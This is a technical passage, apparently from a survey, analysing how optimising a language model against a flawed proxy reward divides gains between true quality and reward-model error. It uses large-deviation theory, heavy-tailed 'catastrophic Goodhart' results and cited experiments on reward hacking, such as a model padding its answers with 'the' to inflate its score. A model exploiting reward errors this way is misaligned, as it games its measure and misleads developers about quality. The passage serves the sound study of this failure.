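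where $h^{(t)}$ counts only the reward still to come. As the number of remaining moves grows, $p^{(t)}$ converges to the driven process. They also show that the driven process has the highest long-run reward among all chains with fixed transitions that spend at most $\delta$ nats per move. This reward is $s=\lambda'(\beta)$, the slope of $\log\rho$.

The rate function for the average reward comes from a version of Sanov's theorem that counts transitions instead of single tokens. By the contraction principle, if one quantity is a continuous function of another, its rate at a given value is the smallest rate among the inputs that produce that value. The average reward is a continuous function of the transition frequencies, so its rate at $u$ is the smallest KL divergence per transition, relative to the base model, among chains whose long-run average reward is $u$. In the binary example, the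 rate at $u=2/3$ is $\frac23\ln2.5-\ln1.5\approx0.205$ nats.

The comparison with best-of-N extends the memoryless result of Yang and colleagues. Take $N=e^{m\delta}$ candidates. The log-ratio of the tilted policy to the base model is $\beta$ times the total reward minus $\log Z_\beta$, so

$$\frac1m\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\|\pi_\beta)\le\delta-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}\!\left[\frac{U}{m}\right]+\frac1m\log Z_\beta.$$

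The best of $e^{m\delta}$ candidates has an average reward close to $s$, because the rate function at $s$ equals $\delta$. The last term tends to $\log\rho$. Since $\delta=\beta s-\log\rho$, the right side tends to zero.

The equivalence therefore still holds when memory is short. As with independent tokens, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and the theorem does not rule out growth in the total divergence.

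### Long contexts and whole-output rewards

The next-token rule holds for any reward with a finite normaliser, even if the reward is not additive or the base model has long memory. It relies only on the base model's probability for a sequence being a product of next-token probabilities.

The eigenvalue theory requires much more, and it faces the two obstacles described earlier for the Gibbs principle applied to tokens: an output almost never revisits a state, and a reward model scores the finished response. Balasundaram and Rameshwar leave the case of mixing, in which distant tokens become nearly independent, to future work. They defend local rewards as natural for some purposes, such as repetition penalties.

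Without locality, $h$ need not settle into a steady pattern. The tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model is the expected sum of its divergences at each token, and it concentrates on tokens that change the expected score. In a mathematical proof, most of the divergence may come from the choice of method in the first line, after which the base and tilted policies almost agree for a long stretch.

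No one can compute $h$ exactly for a real model either, because it averages over every possible completion. Estimating it from sampled completions, or rollouts, is unreliable when a few rare ones dominate the average. In the earlier example, 20 rollouts from opening B have an 82% chance of missing the exploit, which makes the estimate of $h$ 1 instead of 5.02. The sampler then chooses B 27% of the time, compared with 65% under the exact rule. If one of the 20 rollouts is an exploit, the estimate rises to 21 and the sampler chooses B 89% of the time. A poor estimate can therefore hide a reward-model error or exaggerate it. Wu and colleagues consider repeated rollouts to require too much computation for their diffusion models, so they score one quick completion per candidate, which gives up the guarantee of the exact transform.

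### How errors in $h$ accumulate

Rohatgi and colleagues study a sampler that replaces $h$ with an estimate $\hat h$ and draws each token with probability proportional to $\pi_0\hat h$. In their first example, the base model chooses uniformly among the letters $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output is acceptable if it contains no $c$. The estimate is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ when the latest letter is $a$, and exact otherwise. The sampler therefore writes $a$ with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ at every position, instead of one half.

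For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this probability is 0.524. The number of a's in an output of length $m$ shifts by about $0.024m$, while its standard deviation is $0.5\sqrt m$. The largest difference in the probability of any event is therefore about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.55 for 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this difference grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt m$ until it reaches a constant.

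A delayed estimate of the value can be worse than a biased one. In the paper's second example, each token is 0 or 1 with equal base probability, and each 1 multiplies the output's weight by $e$. Under the exact tilt, each token is 1 with probability 0.731. Suppose $\hat h$ assigns each prefix the correct value of the prefix one token shorter. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so the sampler reproduces the base model and achieves none of the available improvement. The sampler's divergence from the tilted policy is about 0.12 nats per token.

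Errors accumulate because $\hat h$ at a prefix can differ from the average of $\hat h$ over the next tokens, in which case the factors no longer cancel along an output. If the two are always equal, the sampler follows the exact tilted policy for a slightly different reward, $\frac1\beta\log\hat h$ evaluated at the complete output. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors of this kind do not grow with length, but fitting the estimates of $h$ separately does not enforce this equality.

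Their remedy is to let the sampler delete tokens. At each step it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it adds a token with weight $\pi_0(y_{t+1}\mid y_{\le t})\,\hat h(y_{\le t+1})$, or removes the last token with weight $\hat h(y_{\le t})$. If we multiply each weight by the current prefix's probability under $\pi_0$, adding a token and removing it have the same weight, $\pi_0\hat h$ at the longer prefix. In the long run, the walk therefore visits each complete output in proportion to $\pi_0(y)\hat h(y)$. If $\hat h$ is exact on complete outputs, this equals $\pi_0(y)e^{\beta U(y)}$, even if $\hat h$ is wrong at shorter prefixes.

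Those errors affect only the running time. When $\hat h$ is within a constant factor of $h$, the method needs roughly $m^3$ steps to produce an output, and a modification reduces this to $m^2$. Rejecting whole outputs until one passes can take exponentially many attempts. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the sampler is guaranteed only to give most typical outputs of the tilted policy a probability not too far below the correct one.

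The experiments support the theory on small tasks. In the three-letter example with trained estimates, backtracking stayed closer to the target than ordinary guided sampling, and its advantage grew with length. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote Python test cases, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70. It did not clearly improve the distribution of their types, and it generally needed more computation.

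Backtracking corrects errors in $\hat h$ but not errors in $U$. In the example with openings A and B, ordinary guided sampling with 20 rollouts would usually underuse the exploit, while backtracking with the exact proxy score would restore it to its full share of about 52% of outputs.

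## How does an extreme proxy reward divide between true value and error?

An output's proxy reward is its true value plus the reward model's error, $U=V+X$, so a very high score can come from a high $V$, a high $X$ or some of each. The most likely split depends on how rare high values of $V$ and $X$ are under the base model, and on how often they occur together. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and the tilted policy exists, tilting by $U$ tilts each of them with the same strength, so mean true value never falls.

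### The contraction principle

Draw $n$ outputs independently from the base model and record their average true value and average error. By the two-dimensional version of Cramér's theorem, the probability that these averages are close to $v$ and $x$ shrinks like $e^{-nI(v,x)}$, where

$$I(v,x)=\sup_{s,t}\{sv+tx-\Lambda(s,t)\},\qquad \Lambda(s,t)=\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{sV+tX}\right].$$

When both multipliers equal $\beta$, $\Lambda(\beta,\beta)$ is the cumulant generating function $\Lambda(\beta)$ of the proxy reward.

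The contraction principle turns this joint rate function into the rate function of the average proxy reward:

$$I_U(u)=\inf_{v+x=u} I(v,x).$$

*A basic introduction to large deviations* (2011) derives this result by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs $(v,x)$ that produce $u$. Each pair contributes about $e^{-nI(v,x)}$, and for large $n$ the largest term dominates the total. *Variational formulation of the Fokker-Planck equation with decay* (2011) quotes this idea as a maxim: "any large deviation is done in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways". The same argument works for any continuous function of a quantity that satisfies a large-deviation principle. A value that no input produces has an infinite rate, as *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (2024) notes.

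If only one pair $(v^*,x^*)$ attains the minimum, every other pair with the same total has a larger exponent, so its share of the batches with average reward $u$ shrinks exponentially as the batch size grows. A large batch with that average reward therefore almost certainly has an average true value close to $v^*$ and an average error close to $x^*$.

### The equal-slope rule

If $V$ and $X$ are independent, their joint rate function is the sum of their separate ones, so

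$$I_U(u)=\inf_v\{I_V(v)+I_X(u-v)\}.$$

At a minimum inside the range of possible values, the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero, which gives

$$I_V'(v)=I_X'(x),\qquad v+x=u.$$

If the slopes differed, we could move a little of the total from the component with the steeper rate function to the other and get a more likely pair. The slope of a rate function at a given value is the tilt strength that makes that value the mean, so the common slope is $\beta$.

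The tilted policy gives the same split without any limit. Tilting multiplies the joint density of $V$ and $X$ by $e^{\beta(v+x)}=e^{\beta v}e^{\beta x}$, up to a constant. The two stay independent, each tilted with strength $\beta$, and their means are the derivatives of their own cumulant generating functions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]=\Lambda_V'(\beta),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[X]=\Lambda_X'(\beta).$$

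These formulas hold for a single output. They agree with the batch result, as Touchette's theorem on the equivalence of ensembles implies.

In convex analysis, the minimum over splits is called the infimal convolution of the two rate functions. According to *Positive and zero temperature polymer models* (2012), its Legendre transform is the sum of the two separate transforms, which here means $\Lambda_U=\Lambda_V+\Lambda_X$. *A variational formula on the Cramér function* (2015) extends the formula to any number of independent terms, including infinite series. If a reward model's error were the sum of independent errors about length, tone and formatting, each would add to the total error the derivative of its own cumulant generating function at the same $\beta$. Merhav (2018), in *An Identity of Chernoff Bounds with an Interpretation in Statistical Physics*, describes a physical version of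 such a sum, in which several subsystems of particles share a total energy and reach a common temperature.

Since $\Lambda_V''(\beta)$ is the variance of $V$ under the tilted policy, the mean true value cannot fall as $\beta$ grows. If the tilt exists for every $\beta$, the mean rises towards the highest value $V$ can take. Kwa and colleagues prove that this mean grows without limit when $V$ has no upper bound. They prove the same for hard conditioning on a single output's reward, provided the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

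When $V$ and $X$ are dependent, we equate the partial derivatives of the joint rate function, and both again equal $\beta$. The means are the partial derivatives of $\Lambda(s,t)$ at $s=t=\beta$. They depend on the joint distribution, so we can no longer calculate each mean from the distribution of $V$ or $X$ alone.

### Gaussian value and error

Let $V$ and $X$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.25. Their rate functions are $v^2/2$ and $2x^2$, with slopes $v$ and $4x$. The slopes are equal when $v=4x$, so an average reward of 5 splits into $v=4$ and $x=1$, with common slope $\beta=4$.

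| Average true value | Average error | Joint rate (nats per output) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 50.0 |

In batches of four outputs with an average reward of 5, the probability density is about 22,000 times higher at an average true value of 4 and an average error of 1 than at an average true value of 5 and an average error of 0. Outputs with a true value of 5 are so rare that a reward of 5 is more likely to come from a true value of 4 and a scoring error of 1.

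The tilted policy at $\beta=4$ has these means and a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model. True value accounts for 80% of the reward at every $\beta$, because each component's share is proportional to its variance. A policy tilted directly by $V$ would reach a mean true value of $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ with the same 10 nats, so the error lowers the achievable mean true value by about a tenth.

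Hard conditioning, which fixes a single output's reward at exactly 5, gives the same means as the tilt but a different spread. $V$ has mean 4 in both cases, but its variance is 1 under the tilt and 0.2 under conditioning. $V$ and $X$ are independent under the tilt, whereas conditioning makes $X$ equal to $5 - V$.

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compares the policy tilted by a proxy reward with the policy tilted by the true reward. When both rewards are Gaussian under the base model, the KL divergence between the two policies is a fixed fraction of the base model's divergence from the true tilt, equal to the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true reward. Here the fraction is one quarter. At $\beta=4$, the base model is 8 nats from the true tilt, and the proxy's tilt is 2 nats from it.

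### When quality has an upper limit

Many tasks have a best possible answer. Suppose that $V$ is $1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, with equal base probability, and keep the same independent Gaussian error. For this $V$, Touchette gives

$$\Lambda_V(\beta)=\log\cosh\beta,\qquad I_V(v)=\tfrac{1+v}{2}\log(1+v)+\tfrac{1-v}{2}\log(1-v).$$

The mean true value is therefore $\tanh\beta$, while the mean error is still $\beta/4$.

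| β | Mean V | Mean X | KL from base (nats) | True value's share of the next small gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 2.69 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 8.69 | under 0.001% |

At first, most of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value. By $\beta=4$ nearly every answer is correct, so any further increase in reward is almost entirely error. Selecting the correct half of the outputs accounts for at most $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats of the KL divergence. The rest comes from favoring answers that the reward model overrates.

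*A Large deviation principle for last passage times* (2018) proves a version of the splitting formula for this case, where one of two independent terms has an upper limit and the other does not. The minimum is then taken only over splits that keep the first term within its limit. When the total is above its typical value, neither term is below its own typical value in the minimising split.

The additional error does no harm here because it is independent of correctness. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise from about 2 to 3 between $\beta=4$ and $\beta=8$, even though the answers' quality would hardly change.

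### When value and error are dependent

Now suppose that $V$ and $X$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $c$, and that $V$ still has variance 1. The tilted means are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]=\beta(1+c),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[X]=\beta(\sigma_X^2+c),$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the error. The factor $1+c$ is the covariance of $V$ with $U$. If it is negative, quality falls as soon as optimisation begins.

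This requires the covariance $c$ between true value and error to be below $-1$, so a negative correlation alone is not enough. The covariance can be that low only if the error varies more than the true value. For example, a reward model might greatly overrate long answers to a question for which short answers are usually better. Let $\sigma_X=2$ and let the correlation between $V$ and $X$ be $-0.6$, so that $c=-1.2$. At $\beta=2$ the mean proxy reward is 5.2, the sum of an error of 5.6 and a true value of $-0.4$. The rate for a batch with these averages is 5.20 nats per output. For a batch with the same average reward but an average true value of zero, the rate is 5.28 nats per output, so large batches with this reward nearly always have a negative average true value.

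Error that averages to zero at every level of true value can still limit quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value $V$ is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ is between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. High rewards then come mostly from outputs of middling quality with a large error, because a true value of, say, 10 is far rarer than an error of 10. Kwa and colleagues say that mean true value tends to zero as we condition on ever higher rewards, but the limit should be 1. Among the outputs with a variable error, those with $V$ near 1 need the smallest error to reach the reward threshold, and this advantage grows with the threshold. The example's main point still holds, since independent error with the same light tails would let true value grow without limit.

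### Where quality peaks

In the Gaussian examples, mean true value is a straight line in $\beta$, so it never rises and then falls. To see when it can, write it as $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Ve^{\beta U}]/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta U}]$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[VU]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(V,U).$$

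Mean true value rises while $V$ and $U$ have positive covariance under the current tilted policy, and it peaks where that covariance becomes negative.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the identity for a tilted distribution of prompts, but the algebra is the same. It also states that the mean of $X$, the gap between proxy and true value, grows whenever $X$ and $U$ have positive covariance. A widening gap therefore doesn't show that quality is falling. In the independent Gaussian example, the gap widens steadily while quality improves four times as fast.

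If response D in the four-response prompt is the fabrication, the true values of A to D are 0, 1, 2 and 0, and mean true value peaks at 0.885 when $\beta\approx0.96$. The covariance of true value and proxy reward is 0.45 under the base model, reaches zero at this peak, and is about $-0.03$ by $\beta=1$.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the change in true value over the whole range from zero to $\beta$, as a covariance under the base model:

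$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(V,\frac{e^{\beta U}}{Z_\beta}\right).$$

This follows because $e^{\beta U}/Z_\beta$ has mean 1 under the base model and converts base averages into tilted ones. For small $\beta$ the right side is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(V,U)$, which matches the derivative at zero. At larger $\beta$ the two covariances can have opposite signs. On the four-response prompt at $\beta=1$, the total gain is $+0.28$ even though quality has already started to fall.

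Because the formula involves only the base model, we can estimate it from base-model samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for proxy reward on a summarisation task and a safety task. Their estimates typically converged with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly for strong tilts. The same method can estimate the gain in true value if someone can label the samples. But it cannot account for kinds of output absent from the sample, such as the rare exploit described earlier, which 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss.

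The covariance also has a simpler form. Tilting does not change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same proxy reward, a property that *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls level-set invariance. The average true value of outputs with a given score,

$$m(u)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V\mid U=u],$$

is therefore the same under every tilted policy, and

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(m(U),U).$$

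If higher scores always mean better outputs on average, $m$ is increasing and the covariance cannot be negative. Mean true value can therefore fall only if $m$ decreases over some range of scores. In the rare-exploit example, the average true value is 5.5 at a score of 6 but 0.5 at a score of 7, because most outputs with the higher score are exploits. Mean true value peaks at $\beta\approx3.44$, when 5.8% of the tilted policy's outputs are exploits.

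### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a reward of 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing, $m$ has only two values. If $p_\beta$ is the tilted policy's pass rate, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(V,U)=p_\beta(1-p_\beta)\,[m(1)-m(0)].$$

This covariance has the same sign at every $\beta$, so on a single prompt, ideal tilting with a pass-or-fail reward cannot make quality rise and then fall. If passing outputs are better on average than failing ones, quality keeps rising as $\beta$ increases, towards $m(1)$, the average quality of the base model's passing outputs.

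Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, define the hack fraction as the probability that a passing response is wrong, averaged over prompts. They state that at the optimum of KL-penalised training, this fraction equals the base model's at every tilt strength, because training raises the probability of all passing responses to a prompt by the same factor.

The share of passing responses that are wrong, pooled over prompts, can still change. Suppose that half the base model's responses to an easy prompt pass, and 2% of those are wrong. On an equally common hard prompt, 1% pass, and half of those are wrong. Across both prompts, about 3% of passing responses are wrong. Under a strong tilt, nearly every response to either prompt passes, and the pooled share rises to 26%, although neither prompt's own hack fraction has changed.

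Actual training can also change the hack fraction. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct product and certain wrong answers. They held the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. The base model's hack fraction was 0.128. After training, it averaged 0.025 when each wrong answer passed on only one problem and 0.160 when the same wrong answer passed on every problem. In the second case, final values ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across ten runs, and the median was below the base model's hack fraction.

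They attribute the trend to shared parameters. Training on a problem where a given wrong answer is accepted makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems, and training on one where it is rejected makes the model less likely to. When they gave each problem its own parameters, the trend almost disappeared. The hack fraction still drifted, because gradient training favours whichever of two equally rewarded responses is already more probable. With shared parameters, the trend appeared at every learning rate for which training converged, but the learning rate affected whether hacking ended above or below the base rate. The ideal tilt does not predict any of these changes.

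### What average accuracy leaves out

To predict how a high reward divides between $V$ and $X$, we need their joint distribution among the high-scoring outputs that tilting makes common. Equivalently, we need $m(u)$ at those scores and the base model's probability of reaching them. We can't get either from the average error on typical samples.

It does give the right answer for weak tilts. If $\pi^V_\beta$ is the policy tilted by true value, *Steered Not Stirred* shows that its KL divergence from the proxy's tilt is approximately

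$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^V_\beta\|\pi_\beta)\approx\frac{\beta^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(X),$$

with a correction of order $\beta^3$. For stronger tilts, *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* gives an exact formula for the divergence in the other direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi^V_\beta)=\beta^2\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(X)\,ds,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_s$ is the variance under the policy tilted by $V+sX$ with strength $\beta$. The error variance that matters is thus the variance under a whole series of tilted policies between the true tilt and the proxy's tilt.

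These variances can be far larger than the one under the base model. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, one base-model output in a thousand is bad, with a true value 1 below the rest and a proxy reward 1 above. At $\beta\approx6.9$, where half of the tilted outputs are bad, the weak-tilt formula gives a divergence of 0.095 nats. The actual divergence is 0.69 nats, and 6.2 nats in the other direction.

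Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound that may seem to rescue average accuracy. For bounded rewards, the true value lost by tilting with the proxy instead of $V$ is at most

$$C_\beta\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(V)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X^2]}.$$

The bound is correct, but $C_\beta$ depends on the tilt strength and can be very large. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the product of the two square roots is 0.002 and the loss is 0.5, so $C_\beta$ must be at least 250.

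Dandapanthula and colleagues make the missing information explicit. Suppose we collect true labels on outputs from some distribution $\rho$ and use them to correct the proxy. The corrected proxy's tilt then falls short of the best penalised objective by at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times(\text{coverage factor})\times\mathrm{Var}_\rho(\text{remaining error}).$$

The coverage factor is the largest value of $\pi(y)/\rho(y)$ over all outputs $y$ and all policies $\pi$ between the corrected proxy's tilt and the true tilt. In the one-in-a-thousand example, if we label base-model samples and leave the proxy unchanged, the factor is about 500, because tilting raises the probability of bad outputs from 0.001 to 0.5.

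Their remedy is to choose better outputs to label. They consider all the rewards within a set distance of the proxy and, for each output, find the highest probability that tilting by any of these rewards would give it. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities minimises the worst-case coverage factor.

Suppose the bad outputs in the example are 100 equally likely responses, and a label corrects the score of only the response it belongs to. According to Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even after 71,000 labels on base-model samples, the tilted policy at $\beta=10$ still produces bad outputs at least 72% of the time, with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, about 1,540 labels on outputs from their distribution are enough to find all 100 bad responses and reduce the total share of bad outputs to about one in 22 million. This guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within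 the chosen distance of the proxy, which the researchers acknowledge developers typically cannot verify.

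## What changes when reward-model error has a heavy tail?

If reward-model error has a heavy right tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while staying almost identical to the base model and gaining almost no true value. The proxy reward $U$ usually has a heavy right tail too. When it does, as explained earlier, $\Lambda(\beta)$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$, no reward-tilted policy exists, and Cramér's rate function is zero above the mean.

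### One output carries the excess

Suppose that $P_{\pi_0}(U>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$, so rewards have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87. For a batch of 100 outputs to average at least 3, the total must exceed its mean by 150. Vogel (2022), in *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables*, gives the classical estimate for power-law tails:

$$P_{\pi_0}(S_n-n\mu>nx)\approx n\,P_{\pi_0}(U>nx).$$

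Here the probability for 100 outputs is $100\times150^{-3}\approx3.0\times10^{-5}$. For 1,000 outputs it is $3.0\times10^{-7}$, only a hundred times smaller. If the Cramér rate were positive, using ten times as many outputs would have raised the first probability to roughly the tenth power.

The right side of the estimate is the probability that a single output supplies the whole excess. One output with a reward of 150 lowers the log-probability by $3\ln150\approx15.0$ nats, while two outputs with rewards of 75 lower it by $6\ln75\approx25.9$ nats. With Gaussian rewards, the reduction grows like the square of an output's excess, so the total excess is most likely to be shared equally among all the outputs.

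Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations of their Sum*, prove a replacement for the Gibbs conditioning principle that holds for subexponential distributions. For these, the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely as one draw to exceed a high level. If we condition $n$ independent draws on a large enough total, all but the largest behave in the limit like independent draws from the original distribution. The largest behaves like a single draw conditioned to account for the excess by itself.

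In a surviving batch of 100 outputs, about 99 are therefore ordinary base-model outputs.

### High reward at almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy $\pi_0$. To see why, let $U$ be the reward shifted to have mean zero under $\pi_0$, and let $p_t=P_{\pi_0}(U>t)$. For any $c>0$ and any threshold $t>c$, there is a policy that gives outputs scoring above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$ and keeps the relative base probabilities within that group and within the rest.

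The mean reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]=\frac ct\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U\mid U>t]+\left(1-\frac ct\right)\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U\mid U\le t].$$

The first term exceeds $c$, and the second tends to zero as $t$ grows because the base mean is zero. For large $t$, the KL divergence satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac ct\log\frac{c/t}{p_t}+\left(1-\frac ct\right)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-p_t}\le\frac ct\log\frac1{p_t}.$$

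The inequality holds because a finite mean makes $p_t$ smaller than $c/t$ for large $t$, so the second term is negative. A heavy tail means that for every $a>0$ there are arbitrarily large $t$ with $p_t>e^{-at}$, and at those thresholds the divergence is below $ca$. We can choose $c$ as large as we like and then choose $a$ to make $ca$ as small as we like, which completes the proof.

The bound also implies that, at height $t$, each unit of mean reward requires about $-\log(p_t)/t$ nats. For a standard normal reward this is roughly $t/2$, which increases with $t$. For an exponential reward with mean 1 it is constant at one nat, and for the power law above it is $3\ln t/t$, which falls to zero as $t$ grows.

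Each policy in the table raises the mean reward in the power-law example from 1.5 to 11.5. For the last column, we assume that true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the base model.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above $t$ | KL from base (nats) | Largest possible rise in mean V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.098 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.013 | 0.16 |
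| 100,000 | 0.0067% | 0.0016 | 0.06 |

The last column is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which holds regardless of how true value and error depend on each other. For any $V$ with a light right tail, the possible gain in mean true value goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true value "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

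Their theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would probably both grow, which might let true value grow too. Under a fixed KL budget, they expect true value to stay near its base level, but their argument is informal. The conclusion is firmer if the objective subtracts the KL divergence from a bounded increasing function of mean reward. Every near-optimal policy then has almost no divergence, and therefore almost no gain in true value.

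They also produced the effect in training. They added an artificial heavy-tailed term, based on how often the word "the" appeared, to the reward for a one-billion-parameter model. The training algorithm adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5, but the model still ended up filling its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. Clipping the reward would have prevented this.

### Conditioning on a high score

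Hard conditioning can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent, that $X$ is subexponential, and that $V$ has a tail lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Then $\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]$ tends to the base mean of $V$ as $t$ grows. This happens because the tail of $X$ is so flat that a few extra units of true value barely change the chance of reaching the threshold. If $P(X>x)=x^{-3}$ and $V$ is standard normal, the mean true value is 0.31 among outputs scoring at least 10 and 0.03 among those scoring at least 100.

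Their theorem that mean true value grows without limit under light-tailed error assumes that $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ tends to zero as $t$ grows. An extra unit of true value then makes an output far more likely to reach a high threshold.

Both theorems assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues write that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same work, calls it probably the weakest part of the preceding post. The low-KL construction does not require independence.

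The effect of tail thickness can change when the error depends on the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They assume that the goal and the error are independent, and show that the tail of the error determines which form applies. Under this assumption, thicker tails make the problem worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption, and in its dependent setting a lighter tail within the heavy-tailed class makes the expected goal fall to zero faster.

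True value may also have a heavy tail. If true value $V$ and error $X$ are independent with power-law tails, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of an extreme score. When $V$ has the heavier tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from true value. When the two tails have the same exponent but $V$'s is three times as thick, $V$ accounts for nearly all of an extreme score about three times in four.

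### Exponential error

An error with an exponential tail lies between the two conditioning theorems. Suppose the error $X$ is exponential with mean 1 and $V$ is an independent standard normal. The tilted policy exists only for $\beta<1$, and under it $V$ has mean $\beta$ and $X$ has mean $1/(1-\beta)$.

| β | Mean V | Mean X | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 10 | 7.10 |
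| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 94.9 |

Mean true value never reaches 1, however large the KL budget. A policy tilted by $V$ alone would reach 1 with half a nat.

Hard conditioning has the same ceiling. For $v<t$, the chance that $X$ exceeds $t-v$ is $e^{v-t}$, so conditioning on $U\ge t$ tilts $V$ with strength 1 below the threshold. Working out the integrals gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]=\frac{A_t}{A_t+P(V>t)},\qquad A_t=e^{1/2-t}\,P(V\le t-1).$$

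Suppose the reward is $V+E$, where the true value $V$ is standard normal and the error $E$ is independent and exponential with mean 1. Among outputs with reward above $t$, the mean of $V$ is 0.34 at $t=0$, 0.89 at $t=2$ and 0.999 at $t=4$. Its limit is 1, so raising the threshold further selects almost only for larger error. If the error has mean $s$ and $V$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the limit is $\sigma^2/s$ above the base mean.

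Neither conditioning theorem covers this case. The exponential distribution is not subexponential, despite the name, and $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ equals $e^{-1}$ instead of tending to zero.

The paper's theorem for KL-penalised policies states that if $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed, $V$ is unbounded and $U$ is continuous, then the optimal policy's mean true value tends to infinity as the penalty coefficient tends to zero. Exponential error is not heavy-tailed by the paper's definition, so the theorem appears to cover it. But when the coefficient is 1 or less ($\beta\ge1$), no optimal policy exists, and the proof assumes that one does. Raising the mean error to $M$ adds only $M-1-\ln M$ nats of KL divergence, so the objective can grow without limit while $V$ stays at its base distribution. The theorem therefore also needs $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta U}]$ to be finite for every $\beta$. With that condition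 and independence, its conclusion follows from the light-tailed split in the previous section.

### Measured tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. The Pythia scores looked normally distributed. The Starling scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests could not clearly classify that tail. On 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores again looked roughly normal. These texts are the more relevant sample because developers start from a trained language model, not one that writes random tokens.

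They also searched for token sequences with extreme Starling scores, using gradients to choose which tokens to change. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in mean reward. That is roughly 520 nats per unit of reward, far from catastrophic Goodhart, which requires this ratio to fall as rewards become more extreme.

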